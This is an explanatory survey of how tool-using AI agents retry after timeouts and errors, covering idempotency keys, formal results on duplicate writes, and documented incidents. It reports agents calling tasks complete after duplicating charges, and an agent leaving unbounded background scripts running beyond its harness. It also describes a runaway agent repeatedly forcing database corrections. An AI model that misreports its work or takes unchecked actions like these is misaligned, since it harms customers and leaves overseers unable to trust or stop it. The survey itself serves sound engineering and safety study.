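# Retry loops and misread feedback in tool-using AI agents

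## How a tool-using agent acts, reads errors and tries again

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model calls tools, reads the results and chooses the next step. The tools can look up an order, charge a card, publish a post or put a new version of a website online. Like other networked software, they can return errors, take too long to answer, or occasionally return a wrong result that looks like success. An agent that misreads such a response may repeat a completed action, such as charging a customer twice for one order, or keep making the same useless call.

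Programmers faced the first of these problems long before agents existed. Leach, in *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, a post for the payments company Stripe, calls it "a classic staple of distributed systems", and counts even two computers exchanging messages as a distributed system. With agents, a language model makes part of the decision to retry by reading text.

### One turn of the loop

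The harness is the software around the model. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven harnesses, most of them built for programming, and defines an agent as a model plus a harness. One part of the harness, the agent loop, alternates between getting output from the model and running tools. It also contains the rules for when to stop and what to do after a failure. A harness can be very small. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research system in the sample, has about 100 lines of code and one tool, while Anthropic's Claude Code has 43 tools.

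Suppose a company asks its agent to charge a customer, Acme, $400 for an invoice and then email the finance team. The harness sends the model this instruction along with a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model answers with a tool call, a short structured piece of text that names the tool "create charge" and gives Acme and 400 as its arguments. Acme has not been charged yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The harness sends a request to the billing service and adds the response to the conversation as a tool result. Then it sends the conversation to the model again. The model writes either another tool call or a message to the user, which ends the loop.

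Bolin (2026) writes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that each new request to the model in OpenAI's coding agent Codex contains the entire previous request, with the latest call and its output appended. The model's only information about its earlier calls is in that record.

Suppose the billing service does not answer and the harness gives up after 30 seconds. The tool result might then read "request timed out", perhaps with a flag marking it as an error. The sample error in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* is one line about an unavailable weather service. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) write in *Same Error, Different Recovery* that "the failure reaches the model only as text inside that history". They use the term "decision step" for the first request that contains a failed result. At that step, the model may repeat the call, change its arguments, call a different tool or answer the user.

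The model cannot see the network connection or the billing service's database, so it cannot tell two events apart if they produce the same line of text. Li (2026) confirmed this by experiment in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*. Li built LIMBO, a simulated set of six services (billing, tickets, mail and others) that can make chosen calls fail in chosen ways. In matched pairs of runs that differed only in whether a timed-out action had gone through, the agents took the same first step 87% of the time. Independent runs of the same situation agreed 82% of the time, so the hidden difference had no visible effect on what the agents did first.

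Many errors are easier to handle than this one, and Woo and colleagues sort them by the right next step. After a transient error, such as a briefly overloaded service, the agent should send the same request again. A fixable error shows what is wrong with the arguments, so the agent should correct them. After an unrecoverable error, such as a missing permission, it should stop and tell the user. For the remaining errors, such as a missing file, the right step depends on the context. Woo and colleagues count a dropped connection as transient, but they warn that the agent should repeat a request only when that is safe, and that a timeout alone doesn't establish that a write failed. So the agent can simply retry a weather lookup that timed out, but not the $400 Acme request, which may already have gone through.

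### What a timeout leaves open

A timeout is the longest that a caller will wait for a reply. According to *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* in the Amazon Builders' Library, Amazon's engineers choose an acceptable rate of false timeouts, such as 0.1%, and set the limit at the time within which the other 99.9% of replies arrive. With that limit, about one call in a thousand times out even though the service is working normally and would have replied a little later. The caller can't tell from a timeout what happened to the work at the other end.

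Leach lists three possible failures that fit Acme's charge well. The connection may never have opened, so there is no charge. It may have broken while the billing service was working, leaving the state of the operation uncertain. Or the charge may have gone through and the connection broken before the confirmation got back, which is a lost acknowledgement. Li adds a worse case, the late commit, in which the request is still in progress when the agent reads "timed out" and the charge goes through afterwards. In LIMBO, that happens 90 seconds after the request in one version of the fault and between 40 seconds and two hours after it in another. An outcome is ambiguous when the agent could have received the same response whether or not the write happened.

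As Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) note in *RetryBench*, retrying risks a duplicate, and not retrying can leave the task undone. If the agent retries, Acme is charged once if the first request never arrived, but twice if only the confirmation was lost. The agent can instead ask the billing service for a list of Acme's charges. If only the confirmation was lost, the list will show the charge. But an empty list could mean either that the first request never arrived or that it is still in progress. Waiting before checking helps if the agent waits longer than the delay, but it usually has no way of knowing how long the delay is.

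The agent can also ask a person. LIMBO includes a simulated operator who looks up the truth and replies after 15 simulated minutes, which is an optimistic assumption about operators. Many payment services let the agent avoid the dilemma by sending an idempotency key with the request, an identifier that ensures the service carries out that request at most once. Many other tools have no equivalent.

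### Reads, writes and actions that bear repeating

The harm a wrong guess can do depends on the action. Repeating a read, such as listing charges or searching tickets, does no damage. A write changes something outside the agent. Some writes are idempotent, meaning that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. In LIMBO's ticket service, setting a ticket's status to closed is idempotent, but adding a comment is not, because repeating it creates a second comment. Even an idempotent write can do harm when repeated, since a colleague may reopen the ticket between the two requests, and the second would then undo her decision.

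Like posting a comment, charging a card, sending an email and starting a deployment (the release of new software to the machines that run it) are not idempotent. Refunding a particular charge is idempotent in Li's billing service. The agent cannot reliably tell from a tool's name whether a call is idempotent. According to the Amazon Builders' Library article, calls that only read are typically idempotent, but calls that create something may not be.

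Two properties of networked services make matters worse. The first is eventual consistency. Many services keep several copies of their data and update them at different times, so a read may briefly return the state from before a write. Li models this with a lag, λ: a read at time *t* shows only writes that took effect before *t* − λ. In LIMBO, the list of charges has no lag, while the ticket search and the sent mail folder lag by 120 seconds. If the list of charges had the same lag, an agent that checked it ten seconds after the timeout would find no charge for Acme whether or not there was one. If the agent concluded from the empty list that no charge had been made, it would charge again.

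The lag also makes errors harder to interpret. A request about a customer whose record is only seconds old may return "not found", and the same request may succeed a moment later, even though an error that indicates a problem with the request is normally a reason not to repeat it.

The other habit is at-least-once delivery. *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, explains that it is fairly simple to perform an action at most once, by sending a single request, or at least once, by resending it until a confirmation arrives, but harder to perform it exactly once. Systems that carry messages between programs often use at-least-once delivery because losing a message tends to be worse than repeating it, so the same request sometimes arrives twice. *Retrying HTTP Requests* (Nottingham, 2016), a draft for the body that sets internet standards, describes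 a related case at a lower level, in which the network itself resends a request's packets.

When LIMBO delivers Acme's request twice, the agent gets an ordinary success message. It has no error to misread and no occasion to check.

### Three layers that may retry

So far, the model has decided when to retry. Two other pieces of software between it and the billing service may also have retried the request before the model receives a response.

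The lowest layer is the network client, the code library that sends the request. AWS's *Retry behavior* documents a typical client, with retry rules that developers currently have to switch on. The library makes up to three attempts by default. It treats a connection timeout or a general server error as transient, and it waits a random time of up to 50 milliseconds before the first retry. The program that called the library receives either a success or the final error, with no list of the earlier attempts.

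LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, offers a harness component that reruns failed tool calls. By default, it retries a call up to two times, waiting about one second before the first retry and about two before the second, and the model receives an error message only after all the retries have failed. A developer can limit the component to particular tools.

The model is the top layer, and it retries by writing the same call again. Some of these retries are harmless. According to Anthropic, when a call is rejected, for example because an argument is missing, Claude tries two or three times with corrections before apologising to the user. Retrying is harmless in that example because the service rejected the call without charging anyone.

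Retries at different layers multiply. With the defaults above, the network client makes three attempts inside each of the harness's three attempts, so the billing service can receive up to nine requests, while the result returned to the model looks like one call that timed out. If the model then tries once more, the maximum rises to eighteen requests. The Amazon Builders' Library article gives the example of a stack of five services with three tries at each level, which puts 243 times the normal load on a failing database. It generally recommends retrying at a single point.

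Acme's worst case takes only two requests. The first goes through, but its confirmation is lost. The network client tries again, the second request also goes through, and this time the confirmation arrives. Acme has now paid $800, but the model's history shows only one call and one success. Nothing in that history is false, and the model could not have found the extra payment by reading it more carefully. Li writes that retries by the harness "sit below the model and are invisible to it".

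Some builders have stopped the lower layers of their software from repeating writes automatically. Composio, which supplies agents with ready-made tools, used to let its software retry writes after timeouts and server errors. According to Composio's *Tool Execution Retries*, newer versions no longer do this for writes that are not idempotent, and people are advised to check the log or the service itself before retrying by hand. The web's rules set a similar limit for proxies, the machines that relay requests. As a correspondent noted on a standards mailing list, a proxy must not automatically retry a request that is not idempotent. Stripe's Ruby library does retry automatically, but it uses an idempotency key so that the customer pays only once.

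### Duplicates and loops

A duplicate side effect is a write that takes effect more times than the task required, and one wrong retry is enough to cause it. The definition includes duplicates that are later reversed because, as Li puts it, "a refunded double charge was still charged". The duplicate harms people outside the conversation, and the agent may not mention it. In Li's main experiment, the agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated something.

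A no-progress loop, by contrast, wastes time and money but changes nothing outside the agent. Suppose the agent has Acme's customer number wrong by one digit. It asks for the list of charges, reads "no such customer", and asks again with the same number, perhaps fifty times. The bill grows faster than the number of calls because every request carries the whole history. If each useless round adds 500 tokens (the chunks of text that models process), a hundred rounds send about 2.5 million tokens of repeated material. According to Bolin, caching saves much of the computation when the start of the prompt has not changed. Caching does not free space in the context window, the maximum amount of text that a model can handle at once.

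The basic loop has no built-in limit on retries. In the version Anthropic documents for developers, the harness keeps running tools as long as the model keeps calling them. Whoever builds the harness decides whether to add any other limit. Mini-SWE-Agent caps cost and steps, and Li's test harness allows 40 tool calls.

Such a cap doesn't prevent duplicates, because a duplicate takes only two calls. An idempotency key makes a repeated charge harmless but doesn't stop the agent from repeating it. Loops and duplicates sometimes occur together, as when an agent mistakes a successful post for a failed one and keeps posting. But a repeated call is not always a mistake. An agent that checks every minute whether a deployment has finished is right to keep checking, even if it gets the same answer several times. Software that detects loops by counting identical calls may wrongly flag these checks.

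The evidence on all this comes from very different kinds of sources. Proofs hold for any model, however capable, but only under stated assumptions about the service. Incident reports show what has gone wrong for actual users but give no rates, and if agents usually report their duplicates as completed work, many incidents probably go unnoticed by anyone who would report them. Surveys of source code and protocols show which loops have no limit and which details of an error reach the model, but not how often either causes trouble. Controlled experiments change one thing at a time, such as the wording of an error, mostly in simulated services. Benchmarks compare many models on recovery from failures, but a benchmark that checks only whether the task got done will pass an agent that charged Acme twice and refunded one of the charges. Trials of remedies test whether a fix reduces duplicates or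 loops, how much time it adds and how much work it leaves unfinished.

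## What can be proved about retrying after a timeout

Li proves two results about retrying after a timeout. Both follow from logic alone, so they apply to every model, however capable. If a timed-out request may still be in progress, an agent cannot guarantee by checking alone that the write happens exactly once, unless it knows how long the request can stay in progress. Sending the request again with the same idempotency key does guarantee this, provided that the service handles keys in a particular way.

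### When different outcomes look the same

Li defines five outcome states, which describe what actually happened to a write: absent (it never ran), committed (it ran once), late (it is still in progress and will run), partial (only some items in a batch ran) and duplicated (it ran twice).

Two outcome states are observation-equivalent for a given response if the response is equally probable in both and every read made before the write becomes visible returns the same result in both. The states absent, committed and late are observation-equivalent for a timeout.

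The second condition makes the equivalence temporary, and whether checking works depends on how long it lasts. If only the confirmation of Acme's charge was lost, reading the list of charges once is enough to tell "committed" from "absent". But if the write lands δ seconds after the timeout, it becomes visible δ + λ seconds after the timeout, where λ is the lag. Until then, rereading the list adds no information, so a better model has no more evidence to work with than a worse one.

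### Why checking first can still charge twice

Suppose the agent sends Acme's charge without a key at noon, and the harness gives up after 30 seconds. The agent waits ten seconds, lists Acme's charges, finds none and charges again. The table shows these steps in two situations. In one, the network lost the first request. In the other, the first request commits late, 90 seconds after the agent sent it, as in one of LIMBO's faults.

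| Time | What the agent does or sees | Charges so far if the first request was lost | Charges so far if it was late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | Sends the charge | 0 | 0 |
| 12:00:30 | Reads "request timed out" | 0 | 0 |
| 12:00:40 | Lists the charges and finds none | 0 | 0 |
| 12:00:45 | Charges again and reads "success" | 1 | 1 |
| 12:01:30 | Has moved on to the email | 1 | 2 |

Up to 12:00:45, the agent has the same history in both columns, so any rule that makes it charge again in one also makes it charge again in the other.

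Li's first proposition generalizes this. It concerns a write that is not idempotent and has no key support. A policy is any method of choosing the next step from what the agent has observed. If a policy is certain to finish the job within *T* seconds of the timeout whenever the first request never ran, then it is certain to cause a duplicate when the first request runs late enough.

To prove this, suppose first that the request never ran. The policy can then finish the job only by sending the request again, so it must do so within *T* seconds. Now suppose the request is instead delayed long enough that the policy gets the same timeout and the same empty reads during those *T* seconds. The policy sends the request again in this case too, and then the original also runs. Choosing at random when to retry doesn't help, because the policy must eventually retry whatever the random choices are.

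Li states the condition for "late by long enough" as δ > *T* + λ. The proof requires only that the original become visible after the retry, or δ + λ > *T*. In the example, *T* is 15 seconds, δ is 60 and λ is zero. An agent that waited five minutes before checking would get this case right, but it would make the same mistake if the charge landed six minutes after the timeout.

Each assumption behind this result suggests a way to avoid it. The agent could choose never to retry, and accept that some jobs may not get finished. Some engineers make that choice for payments. AWS's guide to a toolkit for long-running programs recommends running any card-charging step at most once, with retries switched off.

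It would also help to have a source of information that shows requests in progress, because the proof assumes that a read returns the same result whether or not a request is in progress. A status check that reported "pending" would break that assumption, and so would a person who could look inside the billing service's queue. An ordinary list of completed charges would not, because it leaves out requests that are still in progress.

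### Waiting long enough

The remaining option for a checking agent is to know a limit on the delay. Let Δ be the longest time after the timeout at which the original request can still take effect. The agent waits Δ + λ after the timeout and then reads. The read shows the write if it has happened, so an empty read means the write never happened and never will, and the agent can safely send it again.

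For Acme, suppose the billing company guarantees that no charge takes effect more than 90 seconds after the customer's software sends it. The agent should then check just after 12:01:30 instead of at 12:00:40. It will find the charge and leave it alone.

The agent needs both parts of the wait to avoid sending a duplicate. Suppose the email to the finance team also times out. The agent sends it at 12:02:00 and reads the error at 12:02:30. It knows from the tool's description that the sent mail folder lags by 120 seconds. A careful agent might wait 120 seconds, look in the folder at 12:04:30, find nothing and send the email again. But the original left at 12:03:30 and appears in the folder only at 12:05:30. The agent counted the lag from the error, when it should have counted from the latest moment at which the email could still go out.

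Waiting also works only if the read can identify the particular write. If Acme owes two invoices of $400 each and the list shows one $400 charge, the agent may not be able to tell which invoice that charge paid. The agent also has to wait the full period after every ambiguous write, even when the first request went through immediately.

The limit is the hardest requirement to meet, because few services document one, according to Li, and none of LIMBO's tools do. An agent that guesses the limit is protected only against delays shorter than its guess. In the LIMBO fault whose delay varies, half the delays exceed about nine minutes, so an agent that waited nine minutes would still charge Acme twice in roughly half of those cases. Trials are needed to show how much of a drawback the longer waits are in practice and how they compare with keys.

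### What an idempotency key does at the service

An idempotency key makes a non-idempotent request idempotent by giving the operation a name that every copy of the request carries. For example, it turns "Charge Acme $400" into "Carry out charge 7f3a, which is $400 to Acme, unless you have already done it."

Stripe's *Idempotent requests* documents how this works at a large payments company. The client generates the key, preferably a long random string to avoid accidental duplicates, and sends it with the request. In v1 of its API, Stripe saves the outcome of the first request with a given key, provided it has begun to carry out that request. If a later request has the same key and the same details, Stripe returns the saved response without carrying out the request again. If the details differ, for example because the second request is for a different amount, Stripe returns an error. Stripe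 may delete a key once it is at least 24 hours old, and it treats any request that reuses a deleted key as new.

A service can't always recognise a retry by its contents, because a customer may intend to make the same request twice. Malcolm Featonby gives an example in *Making retries safe with idempotent APIs*, an Amazon Builders' Library article that AWS announced in 2021. In a passage that a reader copied to the annotation site Hypothesis, he describes a customer who asks twice for the same kind of rented server. The second request may be a retry, or the customer may want two servers. Only the customer knows, so Amazon prefers an identifier that the caller supplies. Its server rental service treats some requests as idempotent without one. According to AWS's *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests*, these include permanently shutting down a server, which a customer is unlikely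 to want done twice.

The service also has to look up the key and claim it in one indivisible step. Otherwise two copies of the request that arrived together could both find no record, and both would charge Acme. AWS guidance for agent builders recommends a database operation that creates a record only if none exists, so that two parallel retries cannot both create it. If the harness keeps its own list of completed operations, it can crash after the charge but before it writes the entry. When it restarts, it again has no record of whether the charge went through. The billing service can avoid this problem by saving the charge and the key together.

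Li's second proposition covers a service that carries out each key at most once, answers repeats with the original outcome, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. If an agent keeps sending such a service the request with the same key until it gets a confirmation, the request takes effect exactly once in all five outcome states. At most one copy takes effect because every copy carries the same key, including any still in progress or delivered twice by the network, and at least one does because the agent keeps sending until a confirmation arrives.

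With a key, the agent in the table can charge again at 12:00:45 without checking anything. The second request arrives first and charges the $400. When the original arrives at 12:01:30, the service finds its key on record and does nothing. The key also protects against redelivery, but only if the agent put it on the first request.

### Where real keys fall short of the proof

Real services only partly meet the conditions of the second proposition. The most obvious gap is time, since the proof assumes that the service keeps every key forever. Chargebee, a billing company, recognises a repeated key for 30 minutes. Suppose a request for Acme's charge got stuck for 45 minutes and a retry with the same key went through in the meantime. The stuck copy would arrive after the key had expired, and the service would charge Acme again. Delays therefore still need a limit, even with a key. The agent no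 longer has to wait out that limit, but the service has to keep the key for longer than the slowest copy takes to arrive. Keeping keys for 24 hours is enough for any delay in LIMBO, but it would not protect an agent that a user stopped on Friday and resumed on Monday.

The phrase "until it gets a confirmation" also assumes that a confirmation will eventually come. In v1, Stripe saves errors as well as successes, including 500 server errors. An agent that retries with the same key after such an error gets the same error back for as long as Stripe keeps the key. The retries produce no duplicate results, but an agent that follows the proof's policy exactly ends up in a no-progress loop. In v2, a retry makes Stripe try to finish the failed work where possible and return an updated response, which is closer to what the proof requires.

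Some failed requests in v1 are safe to retry. If a request has an invalid argument, or conflicts with another request that is still running, Stripe has not begun to carry it out and saves nothing under the key. The agent can correct the argument and resend the request, or retry a little later if there was a conflict.

A saved response can also be out of date. AWS describes a service that gives a repeated request the same response as the first, even if the situation has changed since. If a colleague refunds Acme's charge between the two requests, the agent still reads that the charge succeeded. The charge did take place, but the agent would need a separate read to learn whether it has since been refunded.

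### How a language model can defeat a key

Conventional software retries by running the same code with the same stored values, so the key stays the same. An agent usually writes the call again from scratch. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *ACRFence* that the usual protections rely on every attempt sending an identical request, but an agent restored to an earlier point in its work may write a different request ID.

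The simplest failure is retrying with a new key. In LIMBO, Li found agents that added "-retry1" to the original key when they sent the request again. The billing service treats the two keys as two different charges, so both can go through. Adding a key only on the second attempt also fails, because the first request has no key for the service to match. When Li gave every write in LIMBO key support, the duplicates after late commits came from these two mistakes.

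Other failures arise when software computes the key from what the model wrote. A common method is to take a hash, a short code that changes if any character of the input changes. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), Mansoor, Phadke and Rana hash the agent's identity, the type of action, the contents of the request and a time bucket, which is the interval of clock time in which the request falls. The key stays the same if their software computes it once and attaches it to each of its own retries. If the software recomputes the key for each call the model writes, the key can change for two reasons. The model may describe the charge as "Invoice 1107" the first time and "Payment for invoice 1107" the second. Or the two calls may fall on either side of a boundary between time buckets, in which case even identical calls get different keys.

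*Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself* (2026), a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, lists further incidental changes that a model can make, including reordered fields and a field that was missing the first time. Another post on the blog adds an amount rounded differently and a currency code in lower case. These posts give an engineer's reasoning and no measurements, but a key made by hashing the text will almost certainly change if the model changes the text.

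Leaving free text out of the hash helps. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which each tool specifies the fields that determine its key and returns the stored result if the same key recurs within a set period, 24 hours by default. For Acme, the fields could be the customer and the invoice number. But if they were the customer and the amount, a second, intended charge of $400 on the same day would have the same key as the first. The tool would return the earlier success, and the agent would report that Acme had paid both invoices when it had paid only one.

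The tianpan.co post on billing recommends deriving the key from the structure of the agent's run, not from the model's output. Li suggests that the harness fix one key for each intended action and overwrite any other key the model supplies on a retry. This is easy when the business already has an identifier for the operation, such as an invoice number. Otherwise, the harness has to decide whether a second call is a retry or a new request, which is Featonby's problem of the two servers. It allows a duplicate if it mistakes a retry for a new request, and if it makes the opposite mistake, it drops a write the user wanted and returns a success message instead.

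Stripe's comparison of the details catches one of these cases. If the model keeps the key but rewords the description, Stripe returns an error and does not charge again. But the error looks like a fixable mistake in the arguments, so the agent may choose a new key, which clears the error and also removes the protection against a second charge.

### A rule for judging a retry

Liu and colleagues combine the two ways of making a retry safe into one rule, which RetryBench uses to score an agent's decision:

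AdmitRetry(*a*; *o*, *c*) = ProtectedReplay(*a*, *c*) ∨ ∀*w* ∈ *W*(*o*, *c*) [Terminal(*w*) ∧ EffectFree(*w*)]

Here *a* is the proposed retry, including its key if it has one, *o* is what the agent has observed, and *c* is what the tool guarantees about repeats and lookups. *W*(*o*, *c*) is the set of hidden worlds that fit both. The rule permits a retry if the key protects it, which requires the same operation and the same contents while the service still stores the key. It also permits a retry if, in every world in *W*(*o*, *c*), the first attempt has ended and had no effect. "Ended" rules out a late commit, and "no effect" rules out a lost acknowledgement. If the observations contradict the guarantees, no world fits and the second condition is vacuously true. Liu and colleagues require the agent to reject the contradiction in that case rather than treat it as permission to retry.

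In the test, a call times out and a lookup then returns "not found", but the lookup may be out of date. There are three possibilities: the first attempt may have ended without running, may still be running, or may have run without the lookup showing it yet. The table shows how many times the write has taken effect once everything has settled.

| The agent's choice | Never ran and has ended | Still running | Ran, but the lookup is out of date |
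|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a different key or none | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait, or leave the matter unresolved | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stop and treat the task as complete | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only a retry with the original key produces exactly one effect in every column. An unprotected retry duplicates the write in two of the three worlds, and leaving the matter unresolved omits it in one. Waiting has the same result as leaving it unresolved because the test allows only one decision and provides no later reading. The last two rows have the same numbers, but an agent that leaves the matter unresolved does not tell the user that the charge went through, so somebody can look into it, whereas an agent that stops and treats the task as complete gives nobody a reason to look.

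Under the rule, RetryBench assesses a decision by the evidence for it, so it counts an unprotected retry as unsupported even in the first column, where the result is right. That makes sense for an evaluation, because the same decision on the same evidence would have charged Acme twice in the other columns.

As business advice, though, the rule is strict, because it ignores how likely each world is. The three worlds behind "two of three" need not be equally common. Suppose the first request never ran with probability *p*, a duplicate costs *D* and an omission costs *M*. An unprotected retry then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*D*, and leaving the charge alone has an expected cost of *pM*. If *p* is 0.9, retrying is cheaper on average if a duplicate costs less than nine times as much as an omission, but the rule still forbids it. In the rule's favour, an agent rarely has a good estimate of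 *p*, and a person can still make a charge that the agent has reported as unresolved, whereas nobody can recall a second email.

The proofs don't provide any of these quantities. How often real requests take effect after a timeout has to be measured, and Li describes LIMBO's spread of delays as a modelling choice. Whether agents check before retrying, put a key on the first request and keep it on the second depends on the model, its instructions and the wording of the tools. RetryBench's simulation assumes some of the guarantees. Keys nominally last 24 hours, but every call falls within 30 seconds and the simulation has no clock, so a key cannot expire. The simulation also stops after one decision, so it cannot detect an agent that leaves Acme's charge unresolved at one step and sends it again three steps later.

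## Reported incidents of agents repeating actions

An accounting agent at a global financial-services company made more than 15,000 paid API calls (requests to an online service) in under an hour and ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges. Mandiant, Google's security-investigation business, reported the case in *AI risk and resilience* (2026). Pogorelec (2026) covered it for the news site Help Net Security in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026) retells it in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* for Workloft, a firm that runs its own agents.

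A company gave an agent direct read and write access to its billing databases so that it could reconcile anomalies in the ledger. When the agent reached a record with a corrupted null value (a null marks a field as empty), it called a formatting tool, which failed. The agent then repeatedly tried to force a correction through, and each attempt set off another burst of paid calls. The loop also disrupted live business transactions, although nobody had attacked the system.

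The figures work out to more than four calls a second and roughly $3.30 a call. A single model that waits for each result before writing its next call would rarely go that fast, so probably several calls ran at once or each of the model's decisions triggered many calls. If so, limiting the model's turns would have saved less money than limiting spending.

Churchill does not give the error text, so it is unclear whether the agent took the failure to be temporary or simply kept trying. Churchill also does not say who stopped the agent or whether any correction reached the databases twice. The disrupted transactions suggest that this was more than a no-progress loop. Mandiant draws on its own field observations, so it is a stronger source than most for this kind of story, but it does not name the company, and outsiders cannot check the figures.

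### Agents that keep answering each other

A loop can also start without any tool failing. RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* describes two agents that asked each other questions for 11 days in 2025, running up $47,000 in API charges. The team assumed the system was working and discovered the loop only when it checked the dashboard. The newsletter is a second-hand source and credits the story to Teja Kusireddy, an engineer who published an account of it. In a loop like this, each agent receives an ordinary question and has good reason to reply, so software that watches for errors would find none.

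*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of loops that are much better documented. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had email accounts, file storage, a command line and access to the chat service Discord. The agents ran around the clock on OpenClaw, an open-source harness, and the researchers published the Discord logs.

The first apparent loop was a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be replying to each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut one down. A person had actually been stepping in every few messages and getting them to write more. If nobody had looked into it, the episode would probably have been recorded as a runaway loop, which is a reason to be cautious about incidents without logs.

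The researchers then tried to cause a loop on purpose. They began by asking an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash checked at growing intervals for about three minutes, found the files stable and stopped.

Next, they asked Ash to write the time of each check into a file and to monitor the same file to see if it was out of date, so every check would change the file being checked. Ash started two background scripts, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and announced "Setup Complete!" Neither script had a stopping condition. When the user asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly listed the problems, including wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop later. But it left both scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

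In the third attempt, Ash contacted another agent, Flux, to compare notes. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code so the two could compare. Ash worked out what was wrong but did not step in. Flux resolved the confusion after about six minutes.

In the fourth attempt, which produced the long loop, the researchers told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange went on for at least nine days and had used about 60,000 tokens when the researchers wrote it up. The agents also designed a coordination protocol, and Flux scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely.

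The nine-day loop used 60,000 tokens, which cost 60 cents at $10 per million, while RapidFlow Automation's two agents spent over $4,000 a day, so a loop's duration is a poor guide to its cost. The nine-day loop also wasn't a misreading, since both agents were doing what the researchers had told them to do. Flux did misread its feedback in the third attempt, but that ended within minutes. The background scripts are more worrying for anyone who relies on a cap on tool calls, because Ash's own loop ended normally after a few calls, too few to reach a cap, and the repetition continued outside the harness.

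### Loops in bug reports

Public bug reports about coding agents often include the error text, which most accounts of large bills leave out. For *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched reports about two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini-CLI, and two toolkits for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. They kept 3,037 of 32,373 reports that had enough discussion to analyse. Among these, they identified 255 bugs that appear only when the model responds in a particular way and the harness handles that response badly. In 33 of the 255, the agent repeated the same or an equivalent action until it reached a limit or the user intervened.

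One of the 33 began when a user asked Gemini-CLI to edit a file. The editing tool replaces one passage with another, and it needs an exact copy of the old passage to locate it. The agent's copy did not match, so the tool returned "Failed to edit, 0 occurrences found for old_string". The agent reread the file, tried an edit with the same problem and got the same error. It repeated this cycle until it hit the limit or the user closed the session.

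The error message was accurate and fairly specific, and rereading the file was a sensible response. The agent then failed to turn what it had read into a correct argument. Because it read the file between attempts, a detector that looked only for the same call twice in a row would have missed the loop.

The most common trigger for these loops was an argument that the tool or harness could not handle, such as a value in the wrong format. Chen and colleagues found 62 bugs with this trigger, and the outcome depended heavily on the harness:

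| Harness | Retry loop | Crash | Error shown to the user | Wrong result, no warning | Hang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-CLI | 13 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Codex | 6 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| LangChain | 0 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| CrewAI | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues explain that Gemini-CLI often returns the tool's error to the model and lets it try to repair the call, while LangChain often passes on the underlying program error, which ends the run. Letting the model retry can also lead to loops. The table doesn't show which design is better, because it leaves out errors that the agent fixed by itself, which people rarely report as bugs.

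A report about Codex describes a helper agent that tried to repeat the main agent's delegation. The main agent started the helper with a copy of the conversation so far, and the harness added a note telling the helper to treat the next message as its own task. The helper ignored the note and followed the main agent's instructions to start helpers, so it tried to start more.

Another Codex report describes work continuing after a timeout, as the proofs about late commits assume can happen. A command timed out and the harness killed its main process, but a second process that the command had started kept running. The harness kept waiting for that process to finish its output, so Codex hung and the agent never got a result. If the harness had returned "timed out" instead, the agent could have run the command again while part of the first attempt was still running.

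The 33 loops make up 13% of the 255 bugs, but this is a share of complaints, not of runs. Chen and colleagues kept only reports that had attracted comments or proposed fixes, and a loop is hard for a user to overlook. The largest group, with 108 bugs, is silent errors, in which the agent appears to work normally but the result is wrong. A duplicate charge followed by an ordinary success message would be a silent error.

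One of the two silent errors presented as representative resembles a duplicate action, though neither is one. Codex had been editing several files when the harness shortened its long history to save space and left out the edits. Codex then behaved as if it had just started, drew up a new plan and waited for the user. If a harness left Acme's charge out of a billing agent's shortened history, the agent would have good reason to charge Acme again.

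### Failures that no alarm caught

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in which part of a single agent system was failing while every automated indicator looked healthy. The agent is a personal assistant that Wu owns and runs on OpenClaw, with about 40 scheduled jobs. The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. A person reading the agent's output eventually caught about 70% of them, although the system had 4,286 automated tests. Wu acknowledges that this share partly reflects how the incidents were selected, because failures that tests caught early were not counted.

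The 13-hour failure was a kind of loop. After finishing a task, the agent wrote "task complete" notes in HEARTBEAT.md, which it treated as scratch space. OpenClaw reserves that filename for instructions about periodic check-ins. If the file isn't empty, the harness prompts the model to reply with a fixed acknowledgement when nothing needs attention, and the messaging software removes the acknowledgement before sending. The agent answered every message this way for 13 hours, and the user received nothing. The agent got no error, so it had no reason to change what it was doing.

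Two other incidents show how an error can mislead a reader who takes it at face value. An evening digest failed on two consecutive days because the daytime jobs had used up the free quota of a backup model provider. The provider reported this, but its message passed through three pieces of software that each dropped some of the detail, and the final error was "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". That error normally suggests a temporary fault that a retry might fix, but retrying a second later would have failed in the same way.

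The other incident began when a malformed character in text the system had collected from the web caused a request to fail with an HTTP 400 error. A logging mistake then saved the error text where the next step expected research notes. The model at that step, which had been told to find patterns across the notes, wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site that hosts AI models), and the system sent this to the user as a routine digest. A model in this position never decides whether to retry, because it doesn't recognise that anything has failed.

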